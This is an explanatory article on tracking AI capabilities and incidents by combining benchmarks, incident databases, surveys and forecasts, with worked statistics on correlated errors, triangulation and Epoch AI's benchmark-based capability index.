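# Using several independent data sources to track AI capabilities and incidents

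## What is tracked, and which sources exist

Tracking artificial intelligence means using data to find out how fast the capabilities of AI systems are growing and whether the harm they cause is growing too. No instrument measures either one directly. Academics publish test scores, editors and international bodies count accidents and scams, companies announce user numbers, and forecasters estimate probabilities. All of these figures are informative but inaccurate in some way, so interpreting them depends heavily on knowing the direction of the error.

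A *source* is a way of producing data about AI, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), an incident database, a company's usage records or a survey. The *target quantity* is the exact thing someone wants to estimate, including its population and period. "How good is AI at programming?" is too vague to specify one. A specific target quantity would be the length of software task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the best AI systems of late 2025 could complete with a 50% success rate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts that length at just over two hours, but at only 25 minutes for an 80% success rate. A reader who saw these two figures in separate newspapers could easily think one was wrong.

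Estimates can be wrong because of *random error* or *bias*. Suppose a woman weighs 70 kg and her scale reads 2 kg too high. Its readings also vary with how she stands, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. This variation is random error. It raises readings as often as it lowers them, so averaging reduces it. Over 100 weighings, the typical error from this cause falls from 0.5 kg to 0.5/√100 = 0.05 kg. The extra 2 kg is bias, which pushes results in one direction and does not shrink with more data of the same kind. After 100 weighings, her average is precise but still about 2 kg too high. She would learn more from a single weighing on a different make of scale than from another thousand on this one, provided the second scale does not share the first one's fault.

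Data about AI is often plentiful, so much of the trouble with it comes from bias. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor that draws on a commercial news service. The service processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Ten times as many articles would make the monthly totals slightly steadier, but the data would still include only what news outlets chose to print.

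### The main sources

| Source | Who produces it | What it counts | How late it arrives | Who has an interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and outside evaluations | Academics, non-profits, government institutes; developers run many of the tests themselves | Tasks solved under fixed test conditions | Often the day of release for developers' own scores; days to months for outside tests | Developers, who advertise with the scores; test makers, who want people to use their test |
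| Incident databases | Editors who review submissions; automated news monitors | Separate harmful events that reached the news | Days for automated monitors; months or longer for edited ones | News outlets, which prefer striking stories; companies named in the entries |
| Mandatory incident reports | Developers, who report to authorities | Events above a legal threshold of severity | Depends on the law; the public may see little of it | Developers, who face penalties and bad press |
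| User and revenue figures | The companies that sell AI | Active users, sales | Whenever the company chooses to announce them | The same companies and their investors |
| Surveys of firms and the public | Consultancies, universities, statistical offices | People or firms who report using AI, or having trouble with it | Months to a year | Consultancies that sell advice on AI; managers who want to look up to date |
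| Self-reports and expert forecasts | Workers, researchers, forecasters | Beliefs about one's own speed, or about the future | Quick to collect, but forecasts take years to check | Respondents whose careers or reputations depend on AI |
| Developers' internal records | The developers | Usage logs, misuse investigations, internal tests | At once for the developer; for outsiders, only on disclosure | The developer |

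The interests in the last column need not involve dishonesty. For example, a company can run a test five ways and publish only the best result without lying. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), mentions cases where outside testers got lower scores from a model than its developer had reported. It also warns that companies prompt their models so differently that comparisons between them become unreliable. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb a leaderboard, which Meta disputed.

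The two best-known public sources on AI harm are the AI Incident Database, an open repository launched in 2020, and the OECD's monitor. The database accepts reports of alleged harms and near-harms, according to its guide for editors, as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The OECD uses "incident" only for actual harm and classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as "hazards". Human editors review what goes into the database. The monitor uses language models to sort events in a daily run that covers those one to four days old.

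The two sources give very different counts. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), another chapter of the Index, reports 362 incidents in the database for all of 2025. For the monitor, it reports a six-month average of 326 a month as of January 2026, a rate of about 3,900 a year, or eleven times as many. By late 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, including a forged £154 million takeover bid and, filed as a hazard, a German official's prediction that the country could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over fifteen years. Anyone who quotes "the number of AI incidents" should say which source it comes from, because the choice of definition and pipeline changes the count far more than a year of real change is likely to.

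Dates are another problem. Both collections depend on journalists, whose articles may appear months or even years after an event. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that records usually carry the date of the report, which can trail the event by days to months. A count for the most recent quarter therefore includes some older events and omits recent ones that nobody has written up yet. Past totals also change, because editors keep adding incidents to earlier years.

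Some data series that look like separate sources reuse entries from the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to classify the database's reports. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) shows the database's yearly count, taken from the AI Index. The tracker adds useful labels and the chart brings the count to more readers, but neither adds new incidents.

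Legal reporting duties could capture more incidents than the news does, since developers know about failures that journalists never hear of. But for now, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical events, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, TIME, 2026). SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so even complete records under that law would not yet show a trend.

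Deployment figures are less reliable than they look. Bengio and colleagues write that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and elsewhere in the same report that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, a trade-press summary, gives 53% population-level use for generative AI. Worldwide, that would be more than four billion people, so the percentage must refer to a narrower population or a looser definition of use. Readers can't compare it with the 700 million without knowing which. The same summary puts adoption among organisations at 88%, but that figure alone does not distinguish a bank that has rebuilt its back office around AI from one where a single employee has tried a chatbot.

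Asking people directly can reveal things no log records, such as whether their work got easier, but people can be sincerely wrong about this. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of experienced programmers who believed AI was making them more productive, although it slowed them down by 19% on complex coding tasks. Expert forecasts are the only source in the table that covers the future, but a wrong forecast about 2030 may go uncorrected until then.

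The remaining source is developers' own records, which are probably the richest data on how people use and misuse AI, but outsiders see less of them than of any other source. Much of what the public knows about AI in real cyberattacks comes from security analyses that the companies chose to release. Booth, for example, mentions Anthropic's disclosure that it had intercepted a large-scale attack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code. The number of similar unpublished cases is unknown. Developers also run internal safety tests, but according to Stanford HAI they rarely publish the results on a common set of benchmarks that would allow comparison. They are also disclosing less than before. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in 2025.

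### Where a single source runs out

Someone who tracks capabilities with a single test can get a different impression of progress depending on how the scores are reported. Stanford HAI expresses each year's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, as a percentage of a human baseline. On that scale, performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The raw scores are lower, with leading models released in the autumn of 2025 solving about 76% or 77% of the tasks.

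Either way, scores had covered most of the test's range in about a year. People in the field call this saturation, meaning that scores are so high that a test can no longer tell good models from better ones. About 23 points remained, but the last points on a benchmark are often the least trustworthy because some of the questions may be faulty. Stanford researchers reviewed nine other widely used benchmarks and found that 2% to 42% of the questions in each were invalid. An observer with only this benchmark would have recorded a year of great progress and then a slowdown, regardless of how much the models improved next. To find out whether progress had actually slowed, the observer would need a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

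Incident counts have the opposite problem, because they can rise without limit. The AI Incident Database went from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, but harm did not necessarily rise by as much. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents. Press coverage also affects which kinds of incidents the database records. A round-up from the AI Incident Database (2026) describes deepfake scams as prominent in reporting and "therefore reflected in our ingestion trends".

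*AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the OECD's monitor, reports that the number of incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related events in the news stays stable. The monitor's own front page shows that share falling. Harm could be growing quite fast even if its share of coverage shrinks, because product launches and stock-market stories also add to AI news.

A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey found that 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Taken at face value, this means that about as many firms have incidents as before, but those firms have more of them. The survey does not depend on journalists, so it is a useful check on the news-based counts. However, it had no respondents from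 China, and a survey of firms will miss harm to individuals, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice.

The database points to a steep rise, the news share to no rise, and the survey to something in between. The database counts events reported in the press, the news share measures events relative to other AI news, and the survey measures how many firms had a problem. None of them measures the total amount of harm.

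### Two yearly compilations

Two publications already partly bring sources together. The AI Index 2026 is the more statistical of the two. Its nine chapters, as listed by Stanford HAI, run from research and development through the economy and medicine to public opinion, and they mostly collect data series that others produce. Its editors also rescale benchmarks against human performance so that very different tests fit on one chart, and they run the business survey with McKinsey.

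For incidents, they publish figures from both the database and the OECD's monitor, but rely mainly on the database because its records are more stable. They observe that both show a consistent and sharp increase. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two probably draw on much of the same news, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 relies on expert judgement. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Over 100 experts contributed to this second edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues assess the published research on each risk and note where evidence is missing. They also include capability forecasts prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios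 for 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration. They make no policy recommendations. They return several times to the "evaluation gap", their term for the tendency of systems to do better in tests before release than in practical use.

Both publications present their sources on capabilities and incidents side by side, without combining them into a single estimate with a margin of error. They also become outdated quickly. The safety report came out in February 2026 and relies on evidence published before December 2025. It describes existing reviews, including itself, as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field", and says that policymakers who want to know the current state of the field must work through a "patchwork of benchmarks and sources".

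## When several sources are better than one

The argument for combining sources is short enough to write out in full:

1. Every source is wrong by some amount.
2. The sources measure the same target quantity.
3. Their errors are at least partly unrelated, so when one source reads too high, the others will not necessarily do the same.
4. An average of the sources will therefore tend to be closer to the truth than a typical single source, and agreement between them is a reason to believe the answer.

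Anyone who has worked with AI data will accept the first premise, but the second fails more often than people notice. For example, Bengio and colleagues give two time horizons for the length of task AI can handle: just over two hours at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Someone could easily average them to a little over 70 minutes, but that figure would be meaningless because the two horizons are for different success rates.

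The third premise causes most of the trouble. Combining sources still helps somewhat when their errors are partly related, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

### How much averaging helps

Take *n* sources that have no bias and the same typical error *s* (the standard deviation, as with the bathroom scale). Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. At *r* = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at *r* = 1 all the sources are wrong by the same amount every time. The variance of their average, which is the square of its typical error, is

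s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the *n* estimates. The estimates' own variances add up to ns², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of rs². The average is the sum divided by *n*, so its variance is the sum's variance divided by n².

If four sources each have a typical error of 20% and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 10%. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the average's typical error is 20% × √(2.5/4), or 15.8%. The effective number of sources is the number of unrelated sources that would give the same precision. It equals n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors. In this example, it is 4/2.5, or 1.6.

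| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 4 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

An average of correlated sources can be at most as accurate as an average of 1/r unrelated ones, where r is the correlation between sources. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two unrelated sources, and the typical error never falls below 14.1%, however many sources are added. A correlation of 0.5 can arise when half of each source's variance comes from something they all share, which averaging can't remove.

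Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for estimates whose errors follow a joint probability distribution, mainly the normal distribution. They found that the upper bounds on precision tend to be "remarkably low", that the value of each added source can drop quickly, and that even an unlimited number of sources can be worth considerably less than perfect information. This matters for budgeting because the tenth source of the same kind costs about as much to collect as the first, even though it may add much less.

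A bias that all the sources share is worse than random error because averaging doesn't remove it, just as weighing yourself repeatedly on a scale that reads 2 kg too high doesn't correct the reading. Suppose a hundred sources each read 15% too high and also have unrelated random errors of 20%. Averaging shrinks the random error to 2% but leaves the 15% bias. An analyst who estimated the margin of error from how well the sources agreed would report about 2% for a number that was off by 15%.

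Close agreement between sources can be a bad sign, because it may mean they share errors. Two sources that each have a typical error of 20% will typically differ by about 28 percentage points if their errors are unrelated, but by only 9 if their errors correlate at 0.9. The correlated pair looks far more convincing on a chart, yet its average has a typical error of 19.5%, compared with 14.1% for the unrelated pair.

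The formula also assumes that the sources are equally good. If they aren't, a plain average can do worse than the best source alone. Suppose one source has a typical error of 10%, another has 40%, and the errors are unrelated. The plain average has a typical error of 20.6%, so the analyst would do better to use only the first source. For two sources with unrelated errors, the plain average beats the better one only if the worse one's error is less than about 1.7 times as large. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit drops to 1.3. Weighting each source by its accuracy avoids the loss, but in this example it only reduces the error from 10% to 9.7%, and the analyst has to know how accurate each source is.

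### What a second report is worth

Many questions about AI have a yes-or-no answer, and for these the same problem takes a different form. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI-assisted fraud doubled in her country last year. A consumer agency then reports that it did. From the agency's record, she judges that it reports a doubling 80% of the time when one has happened and 20% of the time when one hasn't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which measures how strongly the report favours the hypothesis that fraud doubled.

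The calculation is easiest in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 gives even odds, or 50%. If a newspaper with the same record also reports a doubling, multiplying by 4 again gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

That last step is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once she knows whether fraud doubled, learning what the agency wrote would not help her guess what the newspaper wrote. If the newspaper copied the agency, it would have printed the same story whether or not fraud had doubled. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so she should stay at 50%.

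Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose the newspaper copies the agency half the time and otherwise makes its own enquiries. After the agency's report, the newspaper will announce a doubling 90% of the time if it's true and 60% if it's false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the announcement raises her belief to 60%. But the newspaper can only contradict the agency when it has made its own enquiries, so a denial counts as much as an independent report and takes her back to 20%. So when sources copy from each other, disagreement deserves more attention than agreement.

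### Triangulation

Researchers in other fields have worked on this problem for decades. They call their approach triangulation, which means answering one question with methods that are likely to have different biases and comparing the answers. The term comes from surveying, where it means calculating a distance that is hard to measure from distances that are easier to measure.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), the standard text for psychologists, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Agreement between very similar methods shows that a measurement is reliable, while agreement between very different methods gives reason to think it is valid, meaning that it captures the trait it is meant to. The paper treats the difference as one of degree, since methods can be more or less alike.

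One of their examples uses data from 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The researchers measured each trait twice, through ratings by classmates and through a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of two different traits, courtesy and honesty, correlated at 0.74, while the two measures meant to capture honesty correlated at only 0.12. The word test was quite noisy, which would lower any correlation with it, but even with that noise the two honesty measures could have correlated at up to about 0.55.

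Campbell and Fiske conclude that the results mostly reflect the method, particularly in the classmates' ratings. A popular child probably got high marks for everything. A researcher who had only the ratings would have seen four measures that agreed well, but learned very little about honesty. Several AI benchmarks in the same multiple-choice format could agree for a similar reason.

In medicine, researchers turned to combining several sources because they were disappointed with replication. EASE's *B – Triangulation* (2018), a digest entry from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises a *Nature* article by Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith and gives an estimate that other researchers can reliably replicate only around 40% of published findings. Munafò and Davey Smith argue that replication would not be enough anyway, and recommend using several approaches with unrelated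 assumptions and weaknesses. A study that repeats a biased design will usually repeat the biased result.

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017), a paper on research into the causes of disease, turns this advice into five conditions. Researchers should compare at least two approaches whose main biases are unrelated. The approaches should address the same underlying question. The comparison should allow for differences in when and how long people were exposed to the suspected cause. Researchers should name the main biases of each approach. Where possible, they should also state in advance the direction in which each bias would shift the results, and ideally some of these directions should be opposite.

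These conditions exclude a lot of work that looks varied. According to Lawlor and colleagues, running five statistical methods on one dataset does not count, because all five are subject to the same measurement errors and missing variables. Even different study designs can share a bias. Lawlor and colleagues give the example of the link between LDL cholesterol and heart disease, which researchers can study with a trial of statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) or by comparing people who inherited different genetic variants that affect cholesterol. If the variants act on the same biological pathway as the drug, any other effect of that pathway on the heart will distort both results in the same way.

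#### Why opposite biases help most

Lawlor and colleagues illustrate opposite biases with studies of whether a habit causes bowel cancer. People tend to over-report habits they have heard are harmful. When researchers compare bowel cancer patients with the general public, this over-reporting usually makes the habit look more dangerous than it is. Comparing the patients with people who have other cancers makes the recall problem less likely, but if the habit also caused some of those cancers, it will look safer than it is. If both comparisons show harm, neither bias can easily explain both results.

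For example, suppose a source that leans towards "yes" reports an increase 90% of the time when there is one and 60% of the time when there isn't. A source that leans towards "no" reports an increase 40% of the time when there is one and only 5% of the time when there isn't. Suppose also that we start out 20% confident that there was an increase, and then get two independent reports of one. If both come from sources that lean towards "yes", our confidence rises to only 36%. If one comes from each type, it rises to 75%. However, a source that leans towards "no" will often miss real increases, so its failure to report one is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

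The AI incident figures include such a pair. The database's yearly count probably exaggerates the growth of harm, while incidents' share of AI news probably understates it. Only the count rose. If both had risen, the case for growing harm would be much stronger.

#### When the answers differ

Triangulation can also be useful when the answers differ. Lawlor and colleagues compare three estimates of how much the risk of coronary heart disease falls when systolic blood pressure is 10 mmHg lower. All three showed a benefit, which was largest in genetic studies, smaller in studies that followed people over time, and smallest in drug trials.

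Differences in duration explained the differences between the results better than bias did. The known biases should have exaggerated the benefit in the trials and the follow-up studies, but these found smaller effects than the genetic studies. The trials measured the effect of lower blood pressure over an average of 4.6 years, the follow-up studies over 13.2 years, and the genetic studies over a lifetime of about 55 years. Once the researchers allowed for this, the results were broadly consistent. The three approaches had measured slightly different quantities, and the researchers could tell only because they had written down the expected direction of each bias.

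It's best to choose the sources before looking at their results. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, meaning that researchers choose approaches that complement each other, run them together and then interpret the results as a set. They can vary the method, the population or the way they measure a variable. Someone who picks sources afterwards can always find a few that agree, especially in AI, where there are many to choose from.

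### Does varied evidence always count for more?

Philosophers call the general claim behind this the variety-of-evidence thesis, the view that, other things equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* that the thesis is sometimes false. Philosophers have since argued about how often it fails and why.

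Bovens and Hartmann (2002) set out the model in detail in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. An instrument is either reliable, in which case it is always right, or unreliable, in which case its readings are random regardless of the truth. The experimenter doesn't know which. She wants to know whether two positive readings are stronger evidence if they come from one instrument or from two separate ones.

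In a simple example, a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive reading at random 10% of the time. One positive reading raises the hypothesis's probability to 47%. A second positive reading raises it to 75% if it comes from a separate instrument, but to 87% if it comes from the same one. An unreliable instrument would give two positives in a row only 1% of the time, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works. It raises the chance that the instrument is reliable from 20% to 83%, which gives the experimenter good reason to trust both readings.

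Claveau (2013) objected to the assumption that unreliable sources behave randomly, and assumed instead that they are systematically biased. If a faulty instrument always gives the same answer, a second reading from the same instrument adds nothing. With the same numbers as before, the probability of the hypothesis stays at 47%, while readings from two separate instruments still raise it to 75%, so the thesis holds again.

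Errors in AI data are usually systematic, so checking the same source again tends to repeat them. An incident database that misses harm in countries its editors don't follow will miss it again next year. Rerunning a benchmark, however, is a sensible way to find out whether a high score was luck, because scores vary partly at random from one run to the next.

Claveau also found that when sources are partly independent, making them slightly more independent can sometimes weaken confirmation. In that model, this happens only if the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable, so it is hardly a worry for ordinary research. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that the model's measure of partial independence was inconsistent, and that the counterexamples disappear with a better measure.

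In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier distinguish two ways evidence can vary. Reports can come from sources that would go wrong for different reasons, or they can concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In their model, sources with fully independent reliability always confirm a hypothesis more strongly than sources whose reliability is completely shared, but testing different consequences does not always help.

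In one example, a source has a 75% chance of being reliable and the hypothesis has a starting probability of 50%. Each consequence of the hypothesis is rare, occurring 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A positive report on one consequence raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. A second positive report from the same source, on a different consequence, lowers it to 67%, because two unlikely findings in a row suggest that the source is biased towards "yes". The probability of that bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

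An AI developer that reports a record on one very hard test may well have built a better model. But readers have more reason to wonder how it ran its tests if it reports records on five unrelated ones that even good models rarely pass, and no outsider has checked any of the results.

How often the thesis holds depends on the model. Claveau and Grenier find that testing one consequence twice beats testing two different ones in 28% of parameter settings when the reports share a source's reliability, and in 18% when the sources are independent. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities, because some settings are far more realistic than others, and they call the thesis an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

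In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes use a model in which good instruments can make random errors and biased ones can occasionally give an unbiased result. The thesis still fails, but over a considerably smaller range. Whether it fails depends on how the ratio of false to true positives compares between the two kinds of instrument.

These results don't justify preferring a single source in general. The counterexamples depend on what a second report reveals about the source, and they all assume a model of how the source goes wrong. People who track AI rarely know that much about their data, so seeking sources that would fail for different reasons remains a good default. The advice to look at more aspects of a question is weaker, at least when all the answers come from the same source.

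### Shared origins in AI data

The correlation between the errors of two AI data sources is usually unknown, and there are seldom enough years of data to estimate it. Tracing where each source gets its information is more practical.

| What looks like several sources | What they share | An error that would affect all of them | A possible check from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Incident Database, the AI Index's yearly count, Our World in Data's chart, MIT's tracker | One set of incident records | Wrongly accepted or missing entries | A survey of firms |
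| The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor | Press coverage | A change in how much journalists care about AI harm | A survey of victims |
| A panel of forecasters | The same published benchmarks | A benchmark whose answers models have seen in training | Evidence from real work |
| Several outside evaluations of an unreleased model | Access from its developer | A test version that differs from the one on sale | Tests of the public version after release |

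Copied data can be hard to recognise. Our World in Data's chart takes the AI Incident Database's totals from the 2025 edition of the AI Index. The database's past totals keep changing, so the chart and the database can show different totals for the same year. Both numbers come from the same count at different dates, but a reader who sees a slight difference may think that two teams counted separately and nearly agreed.

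The database and the OECD's monitor are a less extreme case because they select incidents differently, so their errors will overlap only partly. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, which is only a guess, the two together would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent sources.

Automated classification may also link the sources, since both the monitor and MIT's tracker use language models to sort reports. If those models have similar biases, such as treating ambiguous stories as serious, their labels will agree because of those biases, regardless of the actual harm.

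A forecasting panel can have hundreds of members, so it is easy to over-count their forecasts as independent evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper on decision-making, studies experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information. AI forecasters often read the same benchmark results, so if a benchmark exaggerates progress, most of them will be too optimistic.

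Suppose a hundred forecasters each have a typical error of 20%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The typical error of their average is about 14%, not the 2% given by the usual survey formula, which assumes unrelated errors. Adding another hundred similar forecasters would barely reduce it. But adding one equally accurate forecaster whose errors are unrelated to theirs, perhaps someone who works from company accounts and ignores benchmarks, would bring it below 12% if she got a third of the weight. In practice, it's hard to find anyone whose errors are completely unrelated to the panel's, because some events would surprise everyone, whatever sources they use.

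Outside evaluators depend on developers more directly. They need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, and the developer decides which version they get and for how long. If three careful evaluators receive the same unrepresentative version, they will all reach the same wrong answer. The disputed accusation about Meta's Llama 4 variants concerned this kind of error. Evaluators who hope for access to the next model may also be reluctant to publish harsh findings, although this is hard to show from outside. Testing the public version doesn't require special access, but it happens too late to affect the decision to release.

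### A short test for independence

Before counting two sources as two, it helps to ask the following:

1. **Where did each figure start?** Trace both back to the person or system that first recorded the event. If they meet, everything after that point counts as one source.
2. **What is the most likely way for one of them to be wrong?** Suppose it has happened. If the other is now more likely to be wrong in the same direction, their errors are related.
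3. **Could the second source have contradicted the first?** Check whether its producers did their own work, whether they had already seen the other result, and whether they were free to publish a different one.
4. **What happened the last time one of them made a known mistake?** If the other made it too, they probably still share whatever caused it.

The AI Incident Database and Our World in Data's chart, as a pair, fail the first question. The database and the OECD's monitor usually pass it, because the database's editors and the monitor's software process articles separately. But they fail the second question, because a surge of press interest would raise both counts.

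The database and the Stanford HAI–McKinsey survey of firms make a much better pair, because the survey's answers come from managers and could easily have contradicted the database. But managers read the news, and after a year of stories about AI failures they may be quicker to call a software fault an AI incident. That would push the survey's results in the same direction as the database's.

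## Combining benchmark scores into one capability scale

Benchmarks are the most plentiful data on AI capabilities, so they are an obvious place to try combining sources. A plain average of scores doesn't work well, because testers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks. A model with results only on easy tests would come out ahead of a better model with results only on hard ones. Comparing old and new models is especially difficult, because today's models get nearly full marks on many older tests, and older models would have scored close to zero on the hardest new ones.

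*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, helps exam boards compare pupils who sit different papers. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. The paper is by Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's benchmark results into one score. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

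### From scores to a scale

In this method, each AI model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The score we should expect is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

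Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it covers a narrower range. A model needs only about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

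The arithmetic is simplest when every slope is 1, because C − D is then the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one. The logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is 2.197, so X is 2.197 units above the easy test. The logarithm of 0.2/0.8 is −1.386, so X is 1.386 units below the hard test. The two tests are therefore 3.58 units apart.

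Suppose model Y has taken only the hard test and scored 50%. Its capability then equals that test's difficulty, which puts it 1.39 units above X and 3.58 above the easy test. We should therefore expect Y to score about 97% on the easy test. We can make this prediction only because at least one model, X, took both tests.

The prediction also depends on the slopes. If the easy test had a slope of 0.5, the tests would be 5.78 units apart and Y's expected score would be 95%. Two scores from one model can't determine the slopes, so the method needs many models with overlapping results.

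Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusted these numbers to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The current index fits the same curve with Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Neither version uses release dates, so the rise in capability over time comes from the scores.

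### Why the scale needs anchors

The formula depends on the gap between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Expected scores stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. We therefore can't determine the zero point or the size of a unit from the data, so someone has to choose both, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

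Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is defined as the gap between those two models. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

The two anchor models have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Anyone who quotes an index value should therefore give the date.

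A common scale makes some new comparisons possible. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the index to compare the models tested in 12,668 academic papers with the best model available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about half the distance between the two anchors. Most of the papers don't give a test date, so *Frontier Lag* often had to estimate it. The median gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score.

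The scale also predicts results that didn't go into it. Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons and found that a model's capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. Scores on a single benchmark explained a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, which would correspond to a time horizon that doubles every four to five months.

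### What the index assumes

#### One main dimension

Giving each model a single number assumes that a model better at one thing will usually be better at everything else. Ho and colleagues accept that this is a simplification. In their data, Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, the software-engineering benchmark, and several did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The paper also cites an analysis whose author found a second dimension in the scores and called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with poor vision and maths.

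Two models with the same index score can be good at different things, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. Epoch also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* cautions that these scores can't show long-term trends within a field because of how they are fitted to match the general scale.

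Placing people on the scale too makes the problem worse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tests are trivial for humans but hard for AI, so no single difficulty rating fits both. It tries four skill dimensions instead of one.

The choice of benchmarks also affects what the main dimension means. The set in the paper probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit without adding information. The same over-counting happens when two incident charts use one database.

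#### Comparable test conditions

A score depends on the prompt, the computing power allowed and the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions but takes other scores from outside sources, which generally use different harnesses for different models. If a better harness raises a model's score from 50% to 60% on a test with a slope of 1, the model appears 0.41 units more capable on that test even though the model itself hasn't changed.

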